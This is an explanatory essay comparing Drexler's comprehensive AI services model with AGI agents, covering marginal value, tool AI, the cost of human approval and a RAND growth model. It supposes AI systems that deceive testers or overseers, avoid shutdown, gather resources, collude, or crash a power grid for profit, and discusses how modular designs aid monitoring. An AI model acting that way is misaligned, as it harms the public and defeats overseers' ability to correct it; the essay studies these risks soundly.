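# Whether AGI agents offer value that comprehensive AI services do not

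## Services, agents and the properties that separate them

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and then exceed people at every kind of task without being a single artificial mind. The engineer Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, advanced AI is a large and growing stock of systems that each provide a service, and some of them build more such systems. The alternative is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single machine that can do any task, acts on its own and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler argued that a world with comprehensive services would gain little of practical use from an AGI agent. Critics replied that a unified agent would work faster and learn more quickly than any collection of separate systems,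 and that people would therefore build one anyway.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a service or an agent, and people on both sides have used the words loosely.

### The picture Drexler opposed

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The best-known modern treatment of the idea is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the worry in that literature concerns a rational agent, meaning a system that ranks possible states of the world and picks the actions most likely to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

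Drexler accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but disagreed about where it would happen. Good's feedback loop requires AI that can do AI research, but that research does not have to take place inside a single machine that is working on itself. AI research consists of loosely connected technical jobs, such as designing chips or searching for better network architectures, and none of them requires competence at everything. Drexler expected automation to take over those jobs piece by piece.

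He attributed the belief in a self-improving agent to a habit of thought. The only high-level intelligence people had encountered was in animals, which have to persist, act in the world and learn by changing themselves. Engineered systems don't have to do any of this. Developers can run a program only when there is work, train it on records from thousands of other machines, and replace it in the time it takes to download a new version. On this view, researchers who assumed that advanced AI would exist as an individual and learn from its own experience were unknowingly generalizing from biology.

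The origin of an assumption is weak evidence about whether it is true. Features can be worth having even if they are optional, but then someone has to explain what each one is good for.

### Services and the AGI agent

Drexler took the word "service" from software engineering, where it means a task that one party performs for a client. The client may be a person who needs a rocket designed or another program that needs a photograph labelled. Drexler added that a service typically delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, and nearly all of his case about safety and value relies on those bounds. An AI service is therefore an AI system that performs a task within those bounds, however it works internally, and it may itself be an agent.

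Some of what an AI system does may not be a service. Drexler acknowledged that if a system acts for no outside client, it makes more sense to talk about its goals.

Comprehensive AI services are a collection of this kind that has grown until its members can together perform any task. No finite list of services could cover every task, so the model depends on a service that develops new ones. Drexler broke this service down into ordinary steps: interpreting a person's request, asking for clarification, proposing a design, building and testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. Different systems may carry out different steps.

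The "classic" AGI agent is a single, opaque system that develops its own abilities by modifying itself and pursues goals about the state of the world. Drexler compared this model with the services model in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. The agent's default goals are resources and autonomy, while the service's is to complete its task. Improvement comes from a self-improving agent in the agent model and from automated research and development in the services model. Autonomous AGI is "uniquely valuable" in the agent model and "needlessly risky" in the services model.

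### Five properties in one bundle

"AGI agent" is the name of a bundle, and it is easier to ask what the bundle is worth after untying it. Five properties matter for the debate:

- Breadth: how many kinds of task one system can perform.
- Autonomy: acting without a person approving each step.
- Integration: training or running everything as one system, instead of as separable parts with defined interfaces.
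- Self-modification: changing one's own weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), code or methods while in use. An ordinary product waits for a separate development process to upgrade it.
- An open-ended goal: an objective with no fixed end point or budget, such as making as much money as possible.

A goal can be open-ended even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalled that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, described a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Such a machine could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware, because "best possible" sets no limit on the resources it might use. A translation program draws on far more of human life but doesn't have this problem, because its task ends when the sentence is translated.

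A service can be broad. Drexler wrote of services "both narrow and broad", and he expected some service to coordinate the others behind a seamless interface, so a user might not notice the individual services.

A service can also have autonomy. After a 2018 talk that shared the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, an audience member asked Drexler at what point services become agents. He answered that many services already are agents. He was inclined to use the word for any system best thought of as directed toward goals, doing some planning and interacting with the world. His first two examples were an autonomous car and a system that executes military tactics at machine speed, both of which, he said, do something in bounded time with bounded resources.

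"Services versus agents" is a common but poor label for the dispute. It suggests that services are passive tools and only agents act, and careful readers have taken it that way. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, summarized the report sympathetically but described services as things that "just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs". That description fits a translation program but not a self-driving car in traffic. The passive category belongs to an older proposal, Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", which only informs or advises and leaves every action to a person.

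Integration is harder to classify, because a single service may be a neural network that nobody can separate into parts. Drexler did not object to that, but he doubted the value of fusing *all* capabilities into one system. The classic AGI agent therefore differs from a system of services in having integration on that scale, self-modification and open-ended goals.

### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and a senior surgeon intelligent for being able to do difficult things. Drexler pointed out that they would still call the surgeon intelligent if an injury stopped the surgeon from forming new long-term memories. People use the same word for learning capacity and competence because the two usually occur together in humans.

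Machine learning routinely separates learning from performing a task. Training produces a network, which the developer then releases in fixed form, so it does its job without learning anything further. This holds even for reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards for good results. The rewards shape the system's behaviour during training but play no part once it is at work.

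Good and Bostrom both defined superhuman intelligence by competence, as the ability to outperform people at every kind of intellectual work. Drexler objected that readers add learning to this definition and assume that a highly competent machine must keep changing. If competence and learning are treated separately, a highly competent system can stay fixed, and a developer can test the same version that people will use. Likewise, a very general learning algorithm isn't good at anything until it is trained. Developers have limited data and computing, so they have to choose what to train it on, and no choice makes it competent at everything.

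For the five properties, this means that breadth does not imply self-modification. A system can do many things without altering itself, and a developer can widen its range from outside. However, a system that cannot learn on the job has to wait for its next upgrade when it encounters something new, and how much that delay matters has to be measured.

### The C in CAIS and the G in AGI

Drexler argues that a collection of services can be generally intelligent even if no single service can do everything. He takes "general" to mean having an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In a computer, developing a capability amounts to building a system that has it, and the builder need not change in the process. A pool of services that includes builders therefore has this open-ended ability. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean "general" in this sense, and told his 2018 audience that he chose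 a different term only because people who say "AGI" tend to mean an AGI agent. He concludes in the report that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible.

In Alexander's summary of this part, human researchers would still have to apply the insights that AI research services produced, and automating every part of the work would be nobody's first choice. Drexler expected human insight to stay necessary for some time, but he treated nearly complete automation of AI research as the natural end of the trend. Without it, comprehensive services would fall short of general intelligence, because the collection of services could grow only as fast as the staff behind it.

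The equivalence between C and G is true by definition, but it covers only which tasks the services can eventually perform, not how quickly, efficiently or well they perform them. Drexler himself wrote that when a new task falls into a gap between existing services, another system has to train a service to fill it, so the first use involves a delay and requires data and computing. A critic who thinks a single agent would start the new task right away can accept that C equals G and still object to the delay.

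A comprehensive set of services includes the service of building AGI agents, including dangerous ones, as Drexler said explicitly. If the finished agent counts as one more service, then "services can do whatever an AGI agent can do" is trivially true. A fair comparison has to exclude the AGI agent from the services it is compared with.

### Four test cases

Two of the cases below are Drexler's standard examples of services. The coding agent is a newer kind of product, and the company is a version of a danger he raised several times.

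| Case | Breadth | Autonomy | Integration | Self-modification | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | One task, wide knowledge | No | Often one network | No | No |
| Self-driving car | One kind of task | Yes | Several linked components | No | No |
| Coding agent with a one-day job | Many software tasks | Yes, within the job | Usually one model with tools | No | No |
| System told to run a company for profit indefinitely | Whatever the business needs | Yes | Either way | Optional, but the goal favours it | Yes |

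The translation system shows that a system can have extensive knowledge with little agency. Translating chemistry textbooks better takes more knowledge of chemistry, and translating novels better takes more knowledge of human motives, yet the system still takes in one string of characters and returns another. It also shows that one system can integrate many tasks and still be a service. Drexler noted that by 2016 Google had trained one network on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters than its single-pair model and quality reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models.

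A self-driving car constantly makes decisions without anyone approving them, so it is an agent in Drexler's sense. It is also a service, because each trip is a task that ends. Each car need not learn from its own driving, because its maker can pool the experience of many cars, train a new version centrally and send it out.

A coding agent given one day to fix a fault reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time. It usually runs on a foundation model, a single network trained on very broad data and usable for many purposes, so it has more breadth than the car. It may keep notes about the code as it works, which is a form of learning, but its weights normally don't change after release. The result, the time and the budget are all limited. By the definitions above, it is a task-focused agent and therefore a service. The commercial success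 of such agents therefore shows that autonomy is worth paying for, but is not by itself evidence that AGI agents are valuable.

The profit-seeking system meets only half of the definition of a service. It has a client, its owner, but no result completes its job and no budget caps it. Drexler's own version was a reinforcement-learning system with unrestricted access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that some price will fall, then crash a power grid to make the bet pay. It need not be a single integrated machine, since an owner could assemble planning, sales and accounting services and give the assembly a standing order. It need not modify itself either, although the objective favours self-modification because better methods earn more money.

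The coding agent and the profit-seeker differ less than they appear to in the table. If someone removed the coding agent's deadline and told it to keep raising the product's revenue forever, it would have an open-ended goal without any change to its design. Drexler conceded the more general point that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents".

### The question of marginal value

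Drexler claimed that AGI agents "would offer no unique and substantial value in providing general AI services". The claim is about marginal value, meaning what an AGI agent adds over the best available system of services after accounting for the costs of each.

Drexler thought people would probably build AGI agents out of curiosity and long-standing ambition unless somebody actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. He also wrote that badly directed agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. A critic who shows only that someone will build an AGI agent, or that the agent would be dangerous, therefore does not contradict him.

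"Unique" and "substantial" are separate requirements. Suppose one broad network finishes a job in half the time that a team of specialist systems needs. The gain is substantial and favours integration. But if a developer can run the same network on bounded jobs, with fixed weights and a budget, then a service offers the same gain, and it isn't unique to AGI agents. To meet both requirements, a benefit has to depend on the system modifying itself, having a goal without limits, or fusing all its capabilities into one, and it has to be large enough to outweigh the extra cost and risk.

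## Drexler's argument that agents add no compelling value

People who expected AGI agents usually gave one of two reasons. Self-improving AI might almost unavoidably become such an agent, or the agents might be so valuable that hardly anyone could resist building them. Drexler answered the first reason with automated AI research, which improves the technology without any system having to improve itself. His answer to the second, in the 2019 report, was mostly economic. He saw no practical reason for anyone to want an AGI agent once AI services could do every task and build further services on request.

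### The premises

Drexler did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. People value an AI system for the services it delivers. They care about the scope, quality and reliability of those services, and about the time, money and effort it takes to get them.
2. No single service needs every competence.
3. People will keep wanting new services, and development services can supply them.
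4. An AGI agent that can do and learn everything must contain the functional equivalent of a full range of services, a way to coordinate them, and an automated research and development process.
5. Packing all of this into one self-modifying system makes it harder to build. It also takes away ways of testing the parts, comparing them and having them check one another.
6. An AGI agent therefore has no compelling value beyond what services already offer.

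Drexler's argument starts from the premise that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger forces than curiosity about AGI agents. He thought these forces create demand for results, such as a spacecraft design or a disarmed opponent, but don't in themselves create demand for an agent.

Drexler's second premise is only that someone who wants a theorem proved doesn't need the system to be able to drive. He allowed that many tasks share some competences, such as applying physical principles or knowing what behaviour people will accept. The premise doesn't settle whether training a system on everything makes it better at each job.

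Drexler based the third premise partly on the order of events in the usual story of a runaway AGI. In that story, the system first becomes good at improving AI, and only later at modelling the world and planning to seize control. For a while, then, developers have a skilled builder of AI systems that is not yet dangerous. They also have experience with its weaker predecessors, so they know how to train and use it, and could assign it particular development jobs. Drexler saw no compelling reason for them to "package and seal" the whole development process in an opaque box, and he thought a self-improving AGI would be attractive only if nothing comparable were available.

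### Value minus cost

The premises become easier to weigh once the comparison is written out:

marginal value = (agent's value − agent's cost) − (services' value − services' cost)

Value here means what the results are worth to whoever wants them. Cost covers building, running and supervising the system, plus the expected harm if it goes wrong. An agent's net advantage over AI services is the extra value of its results minus the extra cost of getting them.

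In a hypothetical example, services do a job for $20 and the result is worth $100, a net gain of $80. An agent charges $25 but does the job a little better, so the result is worth $110 and the net gain is $85. The agent's marginal value is therefore $5. If the agent also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10,000 of damage, its expected cost rises by $10 and its marginal value drops to −$5. But if the damage would fall on strangers, the buyer may still see a gain of $5.

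The premises about competences, development services and functional equivalence all serve to establish that services and agents can do the same tasks. They can't show that agents add little value beyond services, because an agent might still do those tasks better or faster. That conclusion therefore depends on the premise about difficulty and testing, and on an assumption Drexler put in a section heading, that services solve these problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality".

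| Part of the comparison | Drexler's position | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Equal | True by definition, if comprehensive services are possible |
| Quality | Services lose nothing, because optimising a system for one task cuts effort spent on others | Empirical |
| Speed | Human guidance need not slow AI development | Empirical |
| Difficulty of building | Greater for the agent, which needs conceptual breakthroughs | Empirical |
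| Risk | Greater for the agent, which is harder to test and check | Empirical, and dependent on design |

On speed, Drexler argued that basic AI research needs little human intervention because it produces building blocks that don't act on the world directly. Applications do need guidance, but in his view any system that provides a useful service has to find out what people want.

It is unclear how low the marginal value has to be. Drexler writes "no compelling value" in the section title but "relatively low marginal instrumental value" in a later passage, and a low value can still be positive. In jobs like the invented one, a company that paid the $25 price but bore none of the damage would choose the agent every time for the $5 advantage.

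Computing costs are also falling. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If computing costs fall this way for both agents and services, the cost difference between them shrinks too, while any difference in quality remains. An argument against AGI agents based on their running costs would therefore weaken over time, although Genewein and colleagues noted that more advanced systems may need much more computing.

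A small saving may be enough to keep specialised systems in use. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. It adds that even if the advanced models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

### Is the conclusion true by definition?

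A sceptic could say that Drexler's conclusion follows trivially from his use of the word "comprehensive". If the services cover every task, they cover everything an agent could do, so the agent adds nothing.

The charge is fair for Drexler's claim about which tasks services can do, since only a discovery that comprehensive services are impossible could count against it. It is not fair for his claim about value, because someone could easily discover that an AGI agent does the same tasks in half the time or with fewer mistakes.

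A subtler problem is that the word "service" is broad enough to include agents. Drexler wrote that artificial, intelligent, general agents are "surely useful", and then counted them as services. Whenever a useful new agent appears, a defender of his view can call it a service too, provided its job has limits.

This narrows Drexler's claim to the view that it isn't worth removing the limits on a system's job, combining every ability in one system, or letting that system rewrite itself while in use. Experiments could still prove him wrong about any of these. For example, it would count against him if a system did far better work once it could change its own weights while in use.

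The narrower claim has fewer opponents. Under Drexler's definitions, very general agents that work unsupervised for weeks on assigned projects are services, so he doesn't have to disagree with someone who expects companies to build them.

The limits on services also leave a small gap in what they can offer. An owner who wants a business to grow forever has to keep buying limited jobs, one after another. Whether that works as well as one continuous effort is again a question of fact.

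### The illusion of simplicity

Part of the AGI agent's appeal is what Drexler called an "illusion of simplicity", the idea that one machine improves itself until it can do anything. To improve itself, the machine would have to do everything that AI researchers do, from designing networks to testing them, without their help. To be capable of any task, it would need a full range of skills and some way of combining them. Describing all of this as one machine doesn't reduce the amount of work involved.

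In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an orchestrator, the system that divides up a job and combines the results, has to produce a financial report. It has one agent search for market news and company filings, another extract revenue and net income from the filings, and a third run a trend analysis in code. The orchestrator then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A single system that did so would still have to find the filings, extract the figures and work out the trend.

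Drexler also thought the usual comparison between agents and services was unfair. Discussions of AGI tend to assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning when describing what an agent could do, but one could assume the same breakthrough for services. In correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized the report, he argued that whatever lets an agent's abilities work together smoothly should be available to services too. For instance, services could exchange information as long lists of numbers that no person can read, or developers could jointly train services that often work on the same jobs.

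These points support the view that an agent is no simpler than a system of services, but they don't show that an agent is harder to build, which the argument requires. A smartphone has to do what a camera, a map and a music player do, and people still liked having one device.

Drexler had two reasons for thinking a single agent would be harder to build than separate services. First, he said AGI was widely thought to require conceptual breakthroughs, while services could grow out of ordinary development work. Second, he considered the agent's single objective much harder to get right than a large number of separate ones. A translation service only needs an objective for translating, but the agent needs one that leads it to translate when someone wants a translation, design a bridge when someone wants a bridge, and do nothing that nobody wants.

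The second reason concerns controlling an agent more than building one, so it would not stop someone who was willing to build an agent with a badly chosen goal.

### A planner, an executor and the internet

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pressed this point in an online discussion with Shah. Dai found many reasons in the relevant parts of the report to think that AGI would not arrive before comprehensive services, but hardly any that it would arrive much later. Dai asked why, in a world full of services, someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair internet access so that they could call on other services as needed. People who hoped to seize power before anyone could prepare a defence would have a motive to build such a system quickly.

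Shah had already described a similar pair, with a planner that spends an hour producing a plan and an executor that performs the plan's next step. Both jobs are bounded, so both systems are services. Together they are generally intelligent, but Shah argued that they would lack the instrumental goals that make AGI agents frightening, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any aim.

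Dai replied with the example of a planner asked to cure cancer. Even if it were limited to one hour of thinking, it could still produce a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even killing everyone. A person who read the plan could reject it, but a builder in a hurry might remove whatever makes the plans readable and have the planner write directly for the executor.

Shah admitted the mistake. The dangerous subgoals could still exist, but in the plan rather than the planner. Shah felt this made them easier to deal with but could not fully explain why.

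Shah's other reply was that Drexler would not call Dai's assembly an AGI agent. Shah took the term to mean an integrated system, trained as a whole so that all of its intelligence serves one long-term goal. The planner and executor are not trained together in this way, and their goal depends on what the user asks for. The assembly also allows safeguards, because someone can read the plan or check it against a model of what people approve of. An opaque agent has no separate plan to inspect, and it may resist attempts to change its goal.

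This defends Drexler's wording better than it answers Dai, who wanted to know whether a general and possibly dangerous system would be cheap to build, whatever people call it. If the assembly works well, a fully integrated agent would add little to it, which supports Drexler's claim about marginal value. But this also weakens his reassurance about safety, because people could get most of the agent's abilities, and many of its dangers, by connecting services.

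The discussion did not settle how well the assembly would work or when good long-term planning would arrive. Shah said that the training methods of the time optimised over limited periods, so nobody knew how to produce a system that planned very far ahead. Dai answered that nobody knew how to build many of the other services either, and asked why long-term planning should come last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it was a harder kind of problem, but agreed that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

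Turning a capable model into something that acts, at least, has turned out to take very little engineering. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a coding agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to run it. It scores more than 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human reviewers checked for solvability. SWE-bench also uses the program to compare language models. The program gives each model a command line and a simple loop, in which the model reasons, acts and sees what happened, with no special tools. Nearly all of the ability therefore comes from the model. Each run still ends with one software problem, which makes this a task-focused agent, so Shah's reply about definitions applies to it too. A high score on short repairs also doesn't show that such a program could pursue an open-ended goal competently for a year.

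### What separate parts make possible

If an agent is not much harder to build, more of Drexler's case has to rest on testing and control. He listed several ways to limit a component without understanding what happens inside it. Developers can restrict the information it receives and train it on a narrow set of examples. They can also compress it into a smaller model, which has less room for unrelated knowledge, and reset it to a saved state after each job so that it retains nothing from that job.

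Suppose a system includes a model that predicts whether people would approve of a proposed action. If the model is a separate component, developers can test it alone on thousands of cases, in different settings, before anything depends on it. If the same ability is part of an agent with its own goals, good answers are harder to interpret, because the agent may have predicted honestly or may have had a reason to mislead the testers.

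Separate systems can also compete. Engineers on a complex project often ask for several proposals, send each one to independent reviewers, and appoint a team to attack the design. Drexler expected AI services to fill all of these roles, however capable they became. He noted that some theorists had argued that very advanced agents would share so much knowledge and reasoning that several of them would effectively be a single agent, in which case none could independently check another.

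These benefits come from keeping the parts separate, but some of the performance may come from joining them. When Drexler told Shah that services could use the same methods of integration as an agent, Shah answered that the more they did so, the more opaque they would become. If two services exchange unreadable lists of numbers, people can't easily tell what information either one holds. Drexler therefore can't assume the full benefit of both close integration and easy inspection. The value-minus-cost comparison depends on how much performance a developer gives up for each degree of inspection, and his argument doesn't include that figure.

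Agents in a group are not automatically independent either. Tomašev and colleagues observed that they may all be copies of one base model, and counted this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But it makes checking less reliable, because a reviewer copied from the same model as the designer is likely to miss the same mistakes.

They also warned that groups of agents can cause harm that nobody could have predicted from each agent's properties. The agents might collude or fail to coordinate, for instance, and with so many contributors it is hard to establish who was responsible. Developers can run a standard set of tests on a single AGI, but a network of agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing when it happened.

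Drexler acknowledged that stable components could behave in unexpected ways together. He judged this "inherently more tractable" than trying to contain a self-modifying system that might be working against its developers. That seems reasonable for a system that one organisation designs and can take apart. It is less convincing for a network that grows as strangers connect their agents, which is the case that worried Tomašev and colleagues most. They accepted that people who deliberately build a modular system can include safeguards. Therefore, only carefully designed systems of services have the advantage in testing.

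### Drexler's revisions

Drexler already conceded in the 2019 report that people would probably build AGI agents anyway, with help from advanced services. This complicates the comparison between agents and services, because the difficulty of building agents matters less as services improve. Drexler hoped that by then the same services would have made the world secure enough to cope with agents.

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section in light of large language models, and he changed his mind about complexity. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that one system could therefore have a broad range of abilities, and that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than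 he had expected, and that people would probably develop them.

The concession covers much of the fourth and fifth premises. One system can evidently hold many skills without anyone building each skill separately and then combining them. But a language model that can write code and translate novels doesn't necessarily contain an automated research laboratory, and its weights usually stay fixed while it works. A self-improving agent would still need everything AI development needs.

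Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents had greater value or were safer, and he continued to think them riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents. He also thought language models supported his view. Their breadth makes focused services easier to provide, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular role with a prompt or some extra training.

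When Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* in January 2026, he largely replaced the complexity argument with a description of how institutions carry out large projects. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans with help from AI advisers. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with set budgets while others monitor the results, and the plan is revised as more is learned. Human organisations reached the Moon in roughly this way, though no single person understood the whole project. Drexler concluded that no undertaking, however ambitious, requires an agent with an open-ended objective. He added that the structure can be trustworthy even if some of its components are not.

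This is a different claim from the one he made in 2019. A project that can succeed without an AGI agent doesn't need one, but an agent might still finish it sooner or do better work. The agent's marginal value depends on that difference in speed or quality, which a description of how well the alternative is organised doesn't measure.

Drexler cited industry trends as evidence. Systems with several components had become dominant, orchestration had become central, and the products that companies called "agentic" mostly organised work on particular tasks. These trends show that developers find such systems worth building. They are weaker evidence about AGI agents, because no company was offering a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, so customers had no chance to choose or reject one. Genewein and colleagues treated large groups of agents and the scaling of AGI as two separate routes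 to superintelligence, and thought that both might happen at once.

Drexler's 2026 design also leaves the choice among plans to people. Each choice takes time, and an agent that didn't have to wait for one could move on to the next step.

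## The value of acting without human approval

An AI system that needs a person's approval for each step has to wait during every job. The delay matters more the slower people are compared with the machine, and approval is worth the delay only if people catch enough mistakes. Holden Karnofsky's tool AI involves the full delay, because it is allowed to advise but never to act.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a safe AI agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect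 trickery from such a program, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky noted that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of AGI.

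Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and report what further data would help. People could then stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed that those requests were safe. Other critics argued that some team would build an agent anyway to get ahead of its rivals. Karnofsky thought this called for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe agents.

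He later became less confident. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also expected a tool to show how it reached its answer, but deep learning made this very hard to see. He still thought the approach had some potential.

Tool AI is much more restrictive than Drexler's model, since it would reduce a self-driving car to a navigation display. A successful argument against tool AI may therefore not apply to AI services.

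### People as the slowest step

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern. Gwern argued that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A traveller wants to reach the destination without driving, and an investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires in microseconds. Gwern also claimed that agency makes systems more intelligent, but the economic argument does not depend on that claim.

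The argument that acting without human approval has value rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which people take 10 and software takes 90. If the software becomes 20 times faster, it takes 4.5 minutes. The people still take 10, so the job takes 14.5 minutes and is about 6.9 times faster overall. Even with infinitely fast software, the job would take 10 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

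In general, if people take a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the new time is *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of the old one, and

total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The ceiling is 1/*h*. If software could take over the human step too, and do it *s* times faster, the whole job would be *s* times faster. Dividing that by the formula above gives the gain from removing people, which works out at 1 + *h*(*s* − 1). With *h* at 10 percent, the figures are:

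| Speed-up of the software | Whole job, with approval | Whole job, without approval | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 20 times | 6.9 times | 20 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10.9 times |

Waiting for human approval adds little delay when machines are slow, but accounts for most of the delay when they are fast. Gwern concluded that a company might eventually replace the person with an AI that was worse in many respects, as long as it was fast or cheap enough. In high-frequency trading, programs compete over tiny fractions of a second. No firm could accept a person taking up half the decision time, because decisions could then never become more than twice as fast, however fast the program became.

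Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, though, and many businesses care more about how many jobs they finish. Someone who oversees ten independent projects can review one while the other nine continue, and the company can hire a second reviewer when the first is overloaded. The company has to pay the reviewers, but waiting for approval barely reduces the number of projects it finishes. Trading and driving are different because each decision is urgent, and extra reviewers can't shorten the wait for a single decision.

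A company can also change how often people step in. In the 100-minute example, suppose one approval covers ten steps, so that people take 1 minute in total. The job then takes 5.5 minutes and is about 18 times faster, which is most of the 20-fold gain from removing people altogether. The person might approve a plan and leave the steps to the software, or set limits in advance. Trading firms set tight limits and let their programs act alone within them.

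Developers have acted as though autonomy were valuable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies were trying to make their systems more agentic because customers and investors wanted it. It quotes a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" that year. This supports Gwern's view over Karnofsky's, but the agents on sale were mostly task-focused, and Drexler counts such agents as services.

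### A growth model with tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the RAND Corporation, is the most detailed attempt to quantify the value of autonomy. It compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and can multiply.

Sytsma wrote the output of the two economies as follows:

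Tool World: Y = K^a (A L)^(1−a)

Agent World: Y = K^a [A (L + w L_AI)]^(1−a)

Y is total output, or GDP. K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. The exponent a is capital's share of output, which Sytsma set at 0.35. L_AI is the number of AI workers, and w is the number of human workers each one is equivalent to.

The only difference is the extra term in the brackets. Suppose Agent World has as many AI workers as people and each is as productive as one person. The labour term doubles, and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57 percent, with the same capital and technology. Tool World could get the same increase only by doubling its population or its level of technology.

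The number of AI workers is proportional to computing capital (data centres and chips). Each economy invests part of its output in computing, which gets cheaper every year, so Agent World can in effect buy more workers. After a "takeoff" year, each unit of computing also supports more AI workers as the price falls. Sytsma calls this self-replication.

Technology improves through research:

dA/dt = λ R^β A^(−φ)

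The left side is the rate at which technology advances, and R is the amount of research effort. Sytsma chose λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 percent a year, its actual rate. With β set to 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. The exponent φ, which starts at 0.45, makes each new idea harder to find as knowledge accumulates. RAND's report omits the minus sign from the equation, but its explanation requires one. In Agent World, φ can drift slightly up or down as AI takes over research, because nobody knows whether large numbers of AI researchers would hinder one another.

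In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by a boost from their tools. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, with each AI researcher counting as one or more people.

Little or no direct evidence exists for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma gave them wide ranges:

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Output of one AI worker, in human workers (w) | 1 to 10 |
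| AI workers per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3% to 10% |
| Yearly fall in the price of computing | 15%, until it reaches 1% of the 2025 price |
| Yearly depreciation of computing capital | 15% (10% in one passage) |
| Ideas from one AI researcher, in human researchers | 1 to 20 (1 to 10 in one passage) |
| Boost that tools give a human researcher | 10% to 90% |
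| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |

Sytsma then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with a value drawn at random from each uncertain range. Each run simulated both economies year by year from 2025 to 2045. The two economies always began with the same GDP, capital, population and technology.

### The results

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
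|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large on average. RAND's report also gives this figure as "three times" and "nearly four times".

All three figures exaggerate what happened in a typical run. After 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8 percent a year is only about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent. At the median rate of 4.6 percent, it is about 1.65 times as large. The average of 3.6 is much higher because in a few runs Agent World became hundreds or thousands of times larger.

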